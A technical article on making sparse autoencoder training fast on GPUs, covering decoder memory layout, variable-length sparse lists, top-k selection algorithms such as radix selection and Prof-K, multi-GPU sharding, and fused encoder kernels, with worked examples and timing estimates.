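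To give identical results each time, the program must fix the order of every sum, including the order of tokens within each latent's run, and replace the atomic additions at the boundaries with a second pass that combines partial sums in order. Even a correct kernel may not match the dense product exactly, because the dense product adds in a different order. Comparing the two on small matrices with a tolerance will catch real mistakes, especially if the test includes a latent that is active on every token and one that is active on none.

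### Storing the decoder latent by latent

Each of these kernels assumes that a latent's direction is contiguous in memory. This is usually true of the encoder, whose matrix has one row per latent. PyTorch stores a layer's weights with one row per output, so a latent's decoder direction is usually a column, whose entries are not contiguous. Gao and colleagues therefore store the decoder transposed from this layout so that its reads are coalesced.

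With the usual layout, the gather would fetch sixteen times as much data as it needs. In the example, it would fetch 1.1 terabytes instead of 69 gigabytes and take about 330 milliseconds instead of 20. Sparse decoding would still be about three times as fast as the dense product, which takes 1,137 milliseconds, so someone who benchmarked it only against the dense version could miss that most of the potential speedup had been lost.

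A wrong layout is easy to overlook because the results stay correct. PyTorch normally transposes a matrix by changing how it indexes the numbers, without moving them in memory, so a decoder can have the right shape while its data is still in the slow order. An operation that copies the matrix into standard order can also undo a correct layout. To detect either problem, one can check that neighbouring numbers of a decoder direction are one element apart in memory.

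Splitting the decoder across GPUs can also break up the runs. If each GPU holds a slice of every direction, 8 GPUs with d = 4,096 hold runs of 512 numbers, or 1,024 bytes, which is long enough. With 512 GPUs, the runs would be 8 numbers, or 16 bytes, so every read would waste half of its 32-byte block. Storing each latent's whole direction on one GPU avoids this, but then the GPUs must add up their partial reconstructions.

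### Three ways to decode from a list

A researcher can decode sparsely with existing operations, without writing a kernel. *Cross-Layer TopK* compares three ways to do this, all of which compute the same sum.

The simplest method sets a table of B × n numbers to zero, writes the active values at their positions, and runs the ordinary dense product. This does all the arithmetic that sparse decoding avoids. It can still make sense with several GPUs, because they can exchange short lists of active values and positions instead of full tables or reconstructions, then rebuild the table locally.

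Another method gathers the active rows of the decoder into a temporary table, scales them, and adds each to the output row of its token. PyTorch's index_add function does the last step. This method reads only the active rows of the decoder, but it writes them all to the temporary table before adding them, and the additions are atomic.

The third method gathers, scales and adds the decoder vectors in one fused kernel. PyTorch provides this operation as embedding_bag for language processing, where a program may need to sum the vectors for all the words in a text. An SAE's decoder has the same structure, with latents in place of words. The kernel keeps each token's sum on the chip, so it needs neither a temporary table nor atomic additions. It performs the same computation as the decode routine above.

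The estimates below use the million-latent example and peak H100 rates. They leave out the cost of atomic additions.

| Method | Reads (gigabytes) | Writes (gigabytes) | Temporary storage (gigabytes) | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refill a dense table | 284 | 276 | 275 | 1,220 |
| Gather, then add | 137 | 70 | 69 | 62 |
| Fused embedding bag | 69 | 1 | none | 21 |

If the program scales the gathered rows in a separate kernel, the gathering method needs a second temporary table and about 100 milliseconds. The table of gathered rows has B × k × d numbers and the dense table has B × n, so gathering needs more storage whenever k × d is larger than n, which is common for dictionaries of moderate width. With n = 65,536, d = 2,304 and k = 64, the gathered rows take more than twice as much memory as the dense table they replace.

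*Cross-Layer TopK* found the same order in practice, with the embedding bag fastest and the dense refill slowest, but the times for a whole training step differed much less than the figures in the table.

Several packages now offer ready-made kernels for SAEs. *Flash-SAE* (2026) advertises a 97% reduction in memory with kernels written in Triton, a language for GPU programs. The developer's figure is plausible for the decoder, since with 16,384 latents and k = 64 the lists take about 1% of the memory of Z. It would be surprising for a whole training step, because the weights, the optimizer's averages and the pre-activations take the same memory whichever decoder the program uses.

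*flex sae*, a package that accompanies *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, also has Triton kernels for TopK. Its main licence is permissive, but the TopK file includes code adapted from a Facebook Research project, and that code is limited to non-commercial use.

### When the number of active latents varies

Tables with k columns suit TopK but not JumpReLU, because the number of latents JumpReLU keeps varies from token to token. In the small example, with a threshold of 1.5 for every latent, JumpReLU keeps latents 2, 3 and 4 for token 1 and latents 1 and 4 for token 2.

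Compressed sparse row storage, or CSR, handles such lists by joining them end to end and recording where each token's part begins:

```
latent: 2, 3, 4, 1, 4
value:  2, 3, 2.2, 5, 3
start:  0, 3, 5
```

Token 1 has the entries from position 0 up to but not including 3, and token 2 has those from 3 up to 5. The last number in the third row is the total number of active latents. The decoding kernel changes very little, looping from one start position to the next instead of from 1 to k. PyTorch's embedding_bag also accepts start positions.

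Building the lists is harder than using them because the amount of memory they need isn't known until the active latents have been counted. With exact allocation, one kernel counts the latents above their thresholds for each token, a running sum turns the counts into start positions, and a second kernel writes the entries. Both kernels must read all B × n scores.

At full bandwidth, one pass over the scores takes n/(kd) times as long as gathering the active directions. This ratio is 4 in the million-latent example, so the two passes take 164 milliseconds, while the sum they prepare for takes 20 milliseconds. Even with n = 65,536, d = 768 and k = 64, the two passes take 2.7 times as long as the gather. A benchmark that starts from a finished list therefore leaves out most of the work. A program that already reads every score for another purpose, such as applying the thresholds, can count the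 active latents in the same pass.

Exact allocation also adds a delay that isn't reflected in the number of bytes. The CPU normally sends kernels to the GPU well ahead of time, without waiting for each to finish. But to reserve memory of the right size, it has to wait for the count to come back, and the GPU then sits idle until the CPU sends the next kernel. For a small batch, this pause can last longer than the decoding.

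### Fixed limits and overflow

A program can avoid the count by reserving a fixed number of slots for each token. Building the list then takes only one pass over the scores, and the CPU doesn't have to wait. The extra memory is rarely a problem. At six bytes per slot, 512 slots for each of 131,072 tokens take about 400 megabytes, or 0.15% of the memory for the table of scores.

If a token has more active latents than slots, a kernel that stops writing when the slots are full will drop the extra latents without an error message. With two slots per token, token 1 of the small example loses one of its three latents. Which one it loses may depend on which thread group claims a slot first, so it isn't necessarily the weakest. If the kernel drops latent 3, the third number of the reconstruction falls from 3 to 0.

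During training, a dropped latent also gets no gradient from the token where it was dropped, and the other latents are trained to compensate. These errors are concentrated on the tokens that need the most latents, because those tokens are the most likely to overflow. Overflow can happen even when the average number of active latents is low, because it depends on the largest count in the batch.

Checking the largest count after every step would catch the problem, but if the CPU has to read the result, it must wait again. Keeping a running maximum on the GPU and reading it once every few hundred steps reduces the waiting. This detects the problem late, but the program can go back to the last saved state and raise the limit.

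Sakana AI's *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* describes TwELL, a format developed with NVIDIA that handles tokens with many active entries separately instead of truncating them. It sends the 99% of tokens that are highly sparse through a fast path and stores the rest in a dense backup matrix. Sakana designed TwELL for the layers of language models, so its speed there is weak evidence of how fast it would be in an SAE with a million latents. The same split would suit an SAE if only a few tokens exceed the limit. At a million latents, a dense row for one token takes 2 megabytes, so a thousand such tokens would take about 2 gigabytes.

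During training, BatchTopK is easier to handle than JumpReLU. Its total number of active latents for the batch is always B × k, so the program can reserve memory for the joined lists in advance and compute only the start positions. After training, as *Cross-Layer TopK* describes, a BatchTopK model uses fixed thresholds, because the latents for one text shouldn't depend on which other texts are in the batch. The total then varies as it does for JumpReLU.

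In JumpReLU training, the approximate gradient for the thresholds usually comes from all scores within a certain distance of the threshold, including some just below it. Latents just below the threshold are zero in the forward pass, but the backward pass must still compute their entries in the latent gradient to estimate whether lowering the threshold would help. The backward list is therefore longer than the forward list, by an amount that depends on the distance used. Code that reuses the forward list will compute a different gradient from the dense version.

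### Starting dense and switching later

Early in training, a JumpReLU model may have far too many active latents for any sparse format. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, the baseline JumpReLU model starts with random encoder weights and thresholds of about 0.03. If the scores are normally distributed, these settings let through about 48% of the latents at the first step (our calculation). At that density, a sparse list with six bytes per active latent takes more memory than a dense table with two bytes for every latent. Gathering the active latents' directions would also take over a hundred times as long as a dense product on an H100.

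*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026) therefore starts with dense decoding and switches to an embedding bag when the average number of active latents falls below a set level. It is a library for cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent has a separate decoder direction for its own layer and every later one. This makes the decoder much larger than the encoder, so switching early saves more than it would for an ordinary SAE.

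To choose the level, Draye and colleagues timed both methods at several numbers of active latents, with d = 2,048. As expected, the break-even point rises roughly in proportion to the dictionary's width, but it is well below the simple estimate from bandwidth and peak speed.

| Latents per layer | Estimated break-even on an H100 | Measured break-even | Measured density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 55 | about 20 | 0.12% |
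| 32,768 | 111 | about 50 | 0.15% |
| 65,536 | 222 | about 100 | 0.15% |

Draye and colleagues don't name the GPU used for these timings, though they trained their main model on H100s. A general-purpose embedding bag probably reaches a smaller fraction of the available bandwidth than a good dense product reaches of its peak speed, which would explain the roughly twofold gap. Someone who relied on the estimate would switch too early and slow training for a while. Timing both methods on the actual hardware takes a few minutes and would show when to switch.

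In the paper's main run, on Llama-3.2-1B with 65,536 latents per layer, the number of active latents dropped below 100 by a third of the way through training and continued to fall. If this count is per layer, as the break-even point seems to be, up to a third of the run used dense decoding, so the speedup for the whole run must be smaller than that of a late step. The paper says earlier that not imposing sparsity rules out specialised kernels, which is true at the start of training but not after the switch to sparse kernels.

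TopK doesn't entirely avoid this problem, because some recipes begin with a larger k. *Cross-Layer TopK* starts with 3,600 active latents per token and lowers the number steadily to 360 over the first quarter of training. Its models have 36 layers of 32,768 latents, so the density falls from 0.31% to 0.03%. The starting density is just under the estimated break-even point for an H100 but twice the one Draye and colleagues measured. If their measurement applies here, dense decoding would be faster for about the first 14% of training. The switch to sparse decoding can be scheduled in advance because k is set beforehand for every step.

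In *Cross-Layer TopK*, a layer also goes back to dense decoding if its density exceeds a limit chosen by the user, while the other layers stay sparse. This safeguard matters for any method that sets the number of active latents for all layers together, since some layers then have many more than the average.

### A gradient that stayed dense

The formulas in *Cross-Layer TopK* imply that two dense decoder passes, one for the main loss and one for the auxiliary loss, account for 98% of the operations in a training step. They also imply that sparse decoding cuts the total by a factor of about 56, after which the encoder accounts for 98% of the remaining operations. The measured step time fell by less than a factor of three, because memory traffic and communication fell much less than the operation count.

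The same formulas count the encoder gradient as a dense product. For each token, a sparse kernel would need to cover at most 720 of the 1.2 million latents, the ones active in the main or auxiliary loss. Using DenseSparseMatmul here, as Gao and colleagues do for their SAEs, would remove almost half of the remaining operations. Nearly all of the operations left would be in the encoder's forward pass.

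## Choosing a method for selecting the largest latents

Once the decoder and gradient products are sparse, selection can become the slowest part of the step. In the benchmarks of *Prof-K*, PyTorch's standard routine, torch.topk, took 107 milliseconds on an H100 to find the largest 262,144 of 4.3 billion numbers. The million-latent example has 32 times as many scores and keeps the same fraction of them. At that rate, selection would take 3.4 seconds, three times as long as the encoder product. (The benchmark used four-byte numbers, so two-byte scores may take less.)

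Hardly any of this time goes into arithmetic. Selecthe k largest scores requires a cutoff, the k-th largest score, which depends on all the scores. Most methods therefore read the scores several times, first to narrow down the cutoff and then to collect the scores to keep. In the example, each reading takes 82 milliseconds. Sorting the scores would be wasteful because the decoder can use the selected ones in any order.

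### One cutoff per token or one per batch

In the example, TopK makes 131,072 separate selections from a million scores each, while BatchTopK makes a single selection from all 137 billion scores.

Selecting from each row separately is easier. The GPU can process many rows at once without communication between them, and if a row fits in on-chip memory, the program reads it from main memory only once, even if selection takes several passes. By default, an NVIDIA GPU gives each group of threads 48 kilobytes of fast on-chip memory. That is enough for a row of 16,384 BF16 scores but not for one of 131,072, which takes 262 kilobytes. A program can also compute scores and select latents for a few thousand tokens at a time, then reuse the memory for the next tokens.

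BatchTopK's cutoff depends on the whole batch, so the program must keep or recompute every score until it finds the cutoff, and all thread groups must combine their results after each pass. The number of passes therefore matters most for BatchTopK and for TopK with very wide dictionaries.

### Radix selection

Radix selection finds the cutoff one digit at a time, starting with the most significant. Suppose k = 3 and the scores are these twenty numbers:

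47, 12, 68, 45, 91, 30, 48, 5, 62, 41, 19, 44, 27, 8, 36, 53, 15, 22, 39, 65

The program counts how many scores begin with each digit. There is one in the nineties, none in the eighties or seventies, and three in the sixties. The top three scores are therefore the one in the nineties and the two largest in the sixties. In the next pass, the program counts the last digits of only the scores in the sixties, which are 8, 5 and 2. The second-largest is 5, so the cutoff is 65. A final pass collects every score of at least 65, which gives 68, 91 and 65.

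On a GPU, each "digit" is usually a byte with 256 possible values. A BF16 score has two bytes, so two rounds of counting find the cutoff, while a four-byte number needs four. (The program first flips some of the bits so that their order matches the order of the numbers, including negative ones.)

*UNIQUE* (Deng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-round version for language models that attend only to the most relevant parts of a long text. It holds rows of up to about 23,000 scores on the chip and passes longer rows to a routine from FlashInfer, another library. On an H100, it ran up to 4.8 times as fast as torch.topk and up to 2.0 times as fast as FlashInfer. The paper's list of contributions gives the gain as "at least 2×" over both, which doesn't match the FlashInfer result. The design would suit an SAE with 16,384 latents, whose rows would fit on the chip. With a million latents,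 two counting passes and a collecting pass would each read the scores from main memory, taking about 246 milliseconds in total.

Two-byte scores also produce ties. BF16 can represent only 128 values between 2 and 4. If a token's million scores follow a standard normal distribution, the cutoff for k = 64 works out to about 3.84, and about four scores equal it. Two correct programs can break these ties differently and return different latents, so a test should compare the selected scores and not just the latent indices. A program that keeps every score at or above the cutoff may return more than k latents and overflow a table with k columns.

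Some radix methods discard the losing candidates after each round, which makes later passes shorter. RadiK, a 2024 program that *Prof-K* uses as a baseline, needs about 8 bytes of extra memory per score to do this, four times the size of a BF16 score table. Its speed also depends on the data. On an RTX 3060, it took 5.3 milliseconds to select from 134 million normally distributed numbers, but 15.8 milliseconds when all the numbers lay between 128.6 and 128.7. Their leading digits were the same, so the early rounds discarded almost nothing. Subtracting a randomly chosen element before selection reduced the slower time to 5.6 milliseconds.

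### Searching for the cutoff row by row

*RTop-K* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses binary search to find a cutoff for the scores in each row. The first cutoff it tries is halfway between the row's smallest and largest scores. If too many scores are above the cutoff, the search continues in the upper half of the range, and if too few are, it continues in the lower half.

Token 1 of the small example has scores 1, 2, 3, 2.2, 1.2 and 0.4, with k = 2. The first guess for the threshold is 1.7, and three scores exceed it. The second is 2.35, and only one score exceeds it. The third is 2.025, and exactly two scores exceed it, those of latents 3 and 4.

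The program assigns 32 threads to each row and keeps the row on the chip, so each count is fast. It can also stop after a fixed number of guesses. It then uses the highest guess that at least k scores exceeded as a threshold, and keeps the first k scores above it. After two guesses, the threshold is 1.7. Latents 2, 3 and 4 all pass, and the program keeps 2 and 3 because they come first, although latent 4 has a higher score than latent 2. In an SAE, this error would systematically favour lower-numbered latents. With rows of 256 random numbers and k = 64, stopping after four guesses returned about 81% of the true top 64, and stopping after eight returned 94%.

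Xie and colleagues designed the method for graph neural networks, where rows are short. On an A6000 GPU with rows of 256 to 768 numbers, the exact version, which doesn't stop early, was on average 7.3 times as fast as torch.topk. This advantage shrinks as rows get longer, and above about 6,100 numbers the exact version is slower than torch.topk. Above 8,192, the row no longer fits in the on-chip memory the design uses, so even an SAE with 16,384 latents is too wide.

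Running the same search from main memory would not help. For a million normally distributed scores and k = 64, Xie and colleagues' formula gives about 11 guesses. If each guess requires reading the scores once, the search would take about 0.9 seconds in the example, nearly as long as the encoder product.

### Approximate selection

Accepting a few wrong latents can also save time. TPU-KNN, a 2022 method by Chern and colleagues, divides the scores into buckets, keeps only the largest score in each, and sorts those to find the top k. When two of the true top k fall in the same bucket, the method drops the smaller one, which lowers recall, the fraction of the true top k that it returns.

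With three buckets, the six latents of the small example form the pairs 1 and 4, 2 and 5, and 3 and 6. For token 1, the method returns the correct latents, 3 and 4. Token 2 has scores 5, 0, 0, 3, 0 and −4, and its top two latents, 1 and 4, share a bucket. The method therefore keeps latent 1 and a latent that scores zero, so its recall is 50%. Its reconstruction, (5, 0, 0), matches the input exactly, whereas exact TopK gave (6.8, 2.4, 0). Recall measures agreement with exact TopK, which doesn't always give the best reconstruction because it selects latents by score.

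More buckets mean fewer collisions but a longer list to sort. *A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K* derives a bound on the number of buckets needed for an average recall r, if the top k are placed at random among the n scores:

buckets = k / (2(1 − r + k/(2n)))

For a million latents, k = 64 and a recall of 95%, the bound is 640 buckets, while the formula in the original method gives about 1,230. At 95% recall, a token loses on average about three of its 64 true latents, and the next-highest surviving latents replace them. For 99% recall, the bound rises to about 3,200 buckets, and the average loss falls to 0.64 latents.

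The same paper also describes keeping several scores per bucket, which allows far fewer buckets. Google's existing TPU routine took 305 microseconds to select 1,024 of 262,144 numbers at a recall of about 99%. Keeping four scores in each of 1,024 buckets took 27 microseconds, with slightly higher recall.

One of the paper's tests closely resembles an SAE encoder, though its vectors have only 128 entries. It compares 1,024 vectors with a million others and selects the 1,024 highest scores for each. On a TPU v5e, the matrix product took 7.3 milliseconds and exact selection took 587 milliseconds. Google's approximate routine reduced selection to 118 milliseconds. With four scores per bucket, the paper's method took 10.8 milliseconds to fill the buckets and 3.5 milliseconds for the final sort. The program can also fill the buckets while it computes the scores, as the next section explains. The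 paper leaves GPU tests of its own code to future work, but it credits Key and colleagues with independently developing the same generalisation and writing a GPU version.

Some evidence suggests that SAEs tolerate approximate selection. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), the paper on JumpReLU SAEs, used Google's approximate routine to train the TopK SAEs in its comparisons, and they performed similarly to SAEs trained with exact TopK. This is encouraging for overall reconstruction, but similar average performance could hide damage to rare latents.

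The recall formula may also be less reliable for an SAE than for a search over random data, because latents keep their positions throughout training and the same ones share a bucket at every step. If a bucket keeps only one score, two latents in it can never be active on the same token, even when both features are present. Training might move one of the two features to a latent in another bucket, or it might produce a different dictionary. Shuffling the assignment of latents to buckets between steps would avoid a permanent conflict but make memory access less regular.

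### Sampling a threshold with Prof-K

Prof-K returns the exact top k and usually reads the full list only once. It estimates a threshold slightly below the cutoff from a small random sample, so that one pass can discard nearly everything. The algorithm has four stages:

1. Draw S scores at random.
2. Sort the sample and use its t-th largest score as the threshold.
3. Read all N scores once and copy those at or above the threshold into a buffer with M slots.
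4. Run an exact selection on the buffer.

During the third stage, the program counts how many scores pass the threshold. If fewer than k pass, the threshold was too high, and if more than M pass, the buffer overflowed. In either case the program draws a new sample and repeats the pass, which takes more time but doesn't change the result.

The twenty scores used for radix selection show how to choose t and M. Let k = 3 and S = 4. A threshold equal to either of the two largest scores is too high, because at most two scores pass.

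| Threshold | Chance that fewer than 3 pass | Average number that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Largest in the sample (t = 1) | 36.8% | 4.2 |
| Second-largest (t = 2) | 3.2% | 8.4 |
| Third-largest (t = 3) | 0 | 12.6 |

With t = 2, too few scores pass only when the sample contains the two largest scores, 91 and 68. The chance of this is (4 × 3) / (20 × 19), or 3.2%. If the limit for this failure is 5%, t = 2 is the smallest choice that meets it. A larger t would let more scores through for no benefit.

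A buffer with M slots overflows when fewer than two of the four sampled scores are among the M largest. The probability of overflow is 6.1% with 14 slots and 3.2% with 15, so keeping it below 5% requires at least 15 slots. If the sampled scores are 12, 48, 44 and 53, the threshold is the second largest, 48. Six scores pass (68, 91, 48, 62, 53 and 65), and an exact selection among them returns the three largest, 91, 68 and 65.

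A buffer three quarters as long as the list saves nothing, but the proportions improve quickly with size. Take a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents, k = 32 and 4,096 tokens per batch, which must keep 131,072 of 268 million scores. *Prof-K* gives these parameters for a failure probability of at most 0.1%:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Sample size S | 234,231 |
| Threshold rank t | 152 |
| Buffer slots M | 224,429 |

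On average, about 114 of the sampled scores belong to the true top 131,072. Setting the cutoff at the 152nd-largest sampled score leaves a margin for random variation in the sample. By calculation, about 174,000 scores pass this cutoff on average, so the exact selection processes less than 0.1% of the original list.

These probabilities depend only on ranks, so they hold for any distribution of scores, provided no two scores are equal. With normally distributed BF16 scores, roughly 10,000 would tie at the threshold in this case, but the buffer has about 50,000 more slots than it needs on average.

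Each thread group in the filtering kernel counts the survivors in its block of scores and reserves that many buffer slots with a single atomic addition, rather than one per survivor. The counter keeps rising even when the buffer is full, so it also shows whether to retry. The CPU must wait for the GPU before reading the counter, as with the exact allocation of JumpReLU lists. On an H100, this wait took about 5% of the selection time for a billion numbers and 40% for two million.

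In 40,000 test calls with a failure limit of 0.1%, the first attempt failed 22 times, compared with 27 predicted. There is little reason to raise the limit and accept occasional errors, because raising it to 30% in a version without retries shortened the calls by only about 5% and reduced recall to as little as 87%.

Selecting the 8,192 largest of a billion four-byte numbers on an H100 took 1.7 milliseconds with Prof-K, 5.4 with RadiK, and 26.6 with torch.topk. Reading the numbers once at full memory bandwidth would take 1.3 milliseconds, so a method that reads them all from memory can't be much faster than Prof-K. Prof-K used 4 megabytes of extra memory, and RadiK used 8 gigabytes.

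### Results from SAE training

*Prof-K* also reports tests in real training. They used BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 to 262,144 latents, each trained on GPT-2 XL activations from a billion tokens on a DGX H100. The two runs in each pair differed only in the selection routine. Both routines are exact, so the SAEs in each pair were practically identical and the comparison doesn't need to adjust for quality.

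The ceiling in the table is the speedup if selection took no time, which equals 1 / (1 − selection's share of the step). The table includes five of the eight configurations.

| Latents | Tokens per batch | Step with torch.topk (ms) | Step with Prof-K (ms) | Selection's share | Ceiling | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 4,096 | 50.3 | 41.9 | 18.5% | 1.23 | 1.20 |
| 131,072 | 4,096 | 71.4 | 58.4 | 22.4% | 1.29 | 1.22 |
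| 131,072 | 8,192 | 132.2 | 104.4 | 24.2% | 1.32 | 1.27 |
| 262,144 | 4,096 | 142.8 | 115.0 | 22.4% | 1.29 | 1.24 |
| 262,144 | 8,192 | 264.4 | 203.5 | 25.1% | 1.34 | 1.30 |

Prof-K cut selection time by 81% to 92% across all eight configurations. An even faster selection kernel could therefore speed up this training program by only a few percent more. The run that used the most GPU time, with 262,144 latents and 4,096 tokens per batch, fell from 9.69 to 7.80 GPU-hours.

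The speedup also depends slightly on the number of weights, although the paper attributes it to the total number of scores alone. The third and fourth rows have the same number of scores and both save 27.8 milliseconds, but their speedups are 1.27 and 1.24. The fourth has twice as many weights to update, so the rest of its step takes longer and the saving is a smaller part of the total time.

The ceiling also rises as the rest of the program gets faster. In the last row, everything except selection took 198 milliseconds. GPT-2 XL's activation vectors have 1,600 entries, so at peak BF16 speed the encoder product would take about 7 milliseconds and six dense products about 42. The remaining time may include running GPT-2 XL, but much of it probably comes from operations that could be made faster. If everything except selection took 50 milliseconds, switching to Prof-K would make the step 2.1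 times as fast instead of 1.3 (arithmetic).

Prof-K can also handle the separate rows of an ordinary TopK SAE, though the SAE runs did not test this. On an RTX 3060, with 1,024 rows of 262,144 numbers and k = 64, it was 2.5 times as fast as torch.topk and 1.5 times as fast as RadiK. With rows of 65,536 numbers, it was 1.8 times as fast as torch.topk. Each row requires its own sample, and random reads use memory bandwidth inefficiently. For a row of a million scores and k = 32, Prof-K samples 8,192 scores. The memory system delivers at least 32 bytes for each, so sampling moves about an eighth as much data as reading the whole BF16 row.

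According to its paper, Prof-K has no advantage on small inputs, where the fixed overhead of its four stages takes about as long as a full selection. On an H100, it starts to beat torch.topk above roughly 8 million numbers. The rule for the sample size must also be calibrated once per GPU, although doubling or halving the sample usually changed the time by only a few percent. The paper reports no tests on a list spread over several GPUs.

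### Latents on several GPUs

When each GPU holds a share of the latents, called a shard, no GPU has all of a token's scores. *Cross-Layer TopK* finds the exact top k by having each GPU select its own k largest scores and send them to the others. A latent in the global top k must also be in the top k of its shard, so the combined candidates include the entire global top k. Each GPU then finds the k-th largest candidate and keeps its own latents at or above that cutoff. With R shards, this takes R × k candidates per token, so the GPUs must exchange a lot of data when R is large. Gao and colleagues limit each shard to a "capacity factor of 2", which usually means twice the number it would send if the top k were spread evenly across shards. The total is then about 2k candidates per token, however many shards there are.

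The cap turns exact selection into bucket selection, with shards as the buckets. With k = 64 and 8 shards, each GPU can send up to 16 candidates. If the latents are arranged randomly across shards, this would lose only about 0.03% of the true top k, by calculation. The loss grows when there are many shards with few of the top k in each. OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE used 512 shards, so with k = 256 the cap would allow one candidate per shard and lose about 21% of the true top k. A larger cap would reduce this loss but require the GPUs to exchange more data.

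## Combining the encoder product with the selection

The exact selection methods above start from a complete table of scores. For the 16-million-latent dictionary of Gao and colleagues and a batch of 131,072 tokens, that table would take about 4.4 terabytes in BF16, or 8.6 gigabytes on each of 512 GPUs. These sizes are calculated on the assumption that the program holds the whole batch at once. TopK then keeps at most a few hundred numbers from each row of 16 million.

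### Fewer tokens at a time

The simplest remedy is to process the tokens in chunks, which doesn't change the result of TopK. In the million-latent example, the table takes 275 gigabytes for the whole batch but 1.1 gigabytes for 512 tokens.

However, the GPU must reread the encoder matrix, which is 8.6 gigabytes in the example, for every chunk. These reads take 82 milliseconds in total with 4,096 tokens per chunk and 656 milliseconds with 512. A GPU can read weights while it multiplies, so the reads add little time as long as the arithmetic takes longer. On an H100, this requires more than about 295 tokens per chunk.

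Chunking doesn't have to reduce the training batch size, because a program can add up the gradients of several chunks and run the optimizer once. The library described in EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* works this way. One of its example commands accumulates gradients over eight minibatches and splits each into two microbatches before the encoder, to save memory. EleutherAI's *pkm coders* instead reduced the batch from 32 texts to 16 so that its widest ordinary TopK transcoder would fit on an A40 GPU. A smaller batch means more optimizer updates for the same number of tokens.

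Chunking solves the storage problem but doesn't reduce memory traffic. The GPU still writes every score to main memory and reads it back, which takes 164 milliseconds in the example regardless of chunk size. At a million latents, the H100's 50-megabyte cache can hold the complete scores of only 23 tokens, far too few to keep the arithmetic units busy.

Dividing the latents as well as the tokens avoids this limit. A block of 1,024 tokens by 16,384 latents has 34 megabytes of scores, which may stay in the cache between the product and a separate selection kernel. The program keeps each token's top k from every block. After 64 blocks, it selects the final 64 from 4,096 candidates per token. The result is exact for the same reason as with shards. This method is worth trying first because it can use a library's matrix product unchanged, although the programmer can't be sure the scores stay in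 the cache.

### Selecting from one tile at a time

A fused kernel selects latents before the scores leave the processor that computed them. GPUs already compute a large matrix product in tiles, for example 128 tokens by 128 latents. The fused kernel adds a step after each tile:

```
encode(X, W_enc, k):
    for each block of 128 tokens, in parallel:
        best = k empty slots per token, kept on the chip
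        for each tile of 128 latents:
            scores = X[block] times the transpose of W_enc[tile]
            for each token t in the block:
                for each score above the smallest in best[t]:
                    replace the smallest with this score and its latent
            discard the scores
        write best to the tables of latents and values
```

An empty slot counts as lower than any score. For token 1 of the small example, with k = 2 and tiles of two latents, the list develops like this:

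| Latents in the tile | Scores | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1, 2 | latent 2 (2), latent 1 (1) |
| 3 and 4 | 3, 2.2 | latent 3 (3), latent 4 (2.2) |
| 5 and 6 | 1.2, 0.4 | unchanged |

The final list holds the same latents as exact TopK. In the million-latent example, each token goes through 8,192 tiles, and most scores fail the first comparison. If the latents come in random order, an average of about k(1 + ln(n/k)) scores ever enter the list, or 685 of the million. The kernel writes about 50 megabytes of indices and values instead of 275 gigabytes of scores.

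A batch of 4,096 tokens has only 32 blocks of 128 tokens, but an H100 has 132 processors, so about three quarters of them would be idle. To use them all on a batch this small, the program must split the latents for each block among several processors and merge their lists at the end.

### What the backward pass and the auxiliary loss need

The sparse backward kernels use the selected latents, their values, the input vectors and the two weight matrices. The score of an unselected latent has no gradient and doesn't appear in any other gradient, so the program can discard it without affecting the backward pass.

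PyTorch can't differentiate a hand-written kernel automatically, so the programmer also has to write the backward pass. This pass should return the gradient as a list to avoid storing a full B-by-n table. PyTorch's own backward pass for top-k selection fills such a table, nearly all with zeros, so reusing it would bring back the storage that the forward pass avoided.

The auxiliary loss needs some of the discarded scores, because few of the 512 dead latents it typically uses for each token appear in the main list. A second running list of 512 entries for each of 128 tokens would take about 390 kilobytes, more than one processor's on-chip memory. The practical alternative is to copy the encoder directions of the dead latents into a compact matrix and score them again.

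The time this adds depends on how many latents are dead. When 7% are dead, as in OpenAI's largest SAE, the second product takes 80 milliseconds in the example, and writing and reading its scores takes another 11. In an unfused program with the auxiliary loss, writing the score table once and reading it twice takes 246 milliseconds, so fusion still saves about 155 milliseconds. The saving disappears once about 19% of the latents are dead, and in a run where 90% die, the fused program would be much slower.

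*Flash-SAE* revives dead latents differently, using ghost gradients. It adds a small gradient to latents that haven't fired within a sliding window. According to the developer, this happens in the same fused kernel and takes no extra memory. The published benchmarks don't list its overhead separately.

### Why a fused kernel can be slower

A thread keeps the numbers it is working on in registers, the fastest storage on the chip. If each of 128 threads handles one token, a tile of 128 by 128 scores takes 128 registers per thread, and a list of 64 scores and 64 latent indices takes another 128. NVIDIA GPUs allow 255 registers per thread, so the tile and the list alone exceed the limit, and the excess spills into slower memory. The kernel could instead keep the lists in the processor's shared on-chip memory. They would take 49 kilobytes there, but the matrix product uses the same memory to hold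 incoming weights.

Updating the list also interrupts the multiplication. The matrix units only multiply, so they sit idle while ordinary arithmetic units do the comparisons and insertions, unless another group of threads has a tile ready. Insertions are rare for a single token, but a block of 128 tokens averages about 11 per tile, and even the last tiles have about one each. NVIDIA GPUs run threads in groups of 32 that execute together, so one thread's insertion can delay the other 31.

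The third difficulty is the matrix product itself. NVIDIA has tuned cuBLAS, its matrix library, for each generation of GPU, and a hand-written product may not match its speed. If cuBLAS reaches 75% of peak speed in the million-latent example, the product takes 1,516 milliseconds, and moving the scores brings the total to 1,680 milliseconds. A fused kernel has to reach 68% of peak to be faster. With d = 768, where moving the scores takes a larger share of the time, 48% would be enough.

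This estimate assumes that separate selection takes no longer than reading the scores once. At the benchmarked rate, torch.topk would take 3.4 seconds in the example, so even a poor fused kernel would be faster than a program that used it. Much of that speedup would come from replacing torch.topk, and a better stand-alone selection routine could provide that part without fusion.

### Thresholds and group maxima

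A fixed threshold removes most of these problems. With JumpReLU, a thread compares each score with one threshold and can discard low scores without keeping a list. If an average of 64 latents out of a million are active, a tile of 128 by 128 scores contains about one score above the threshold on average, so the kernel writes almost nothing. During training, the kernel must also save the scores near each threshold, because the approximate gradient uses them.

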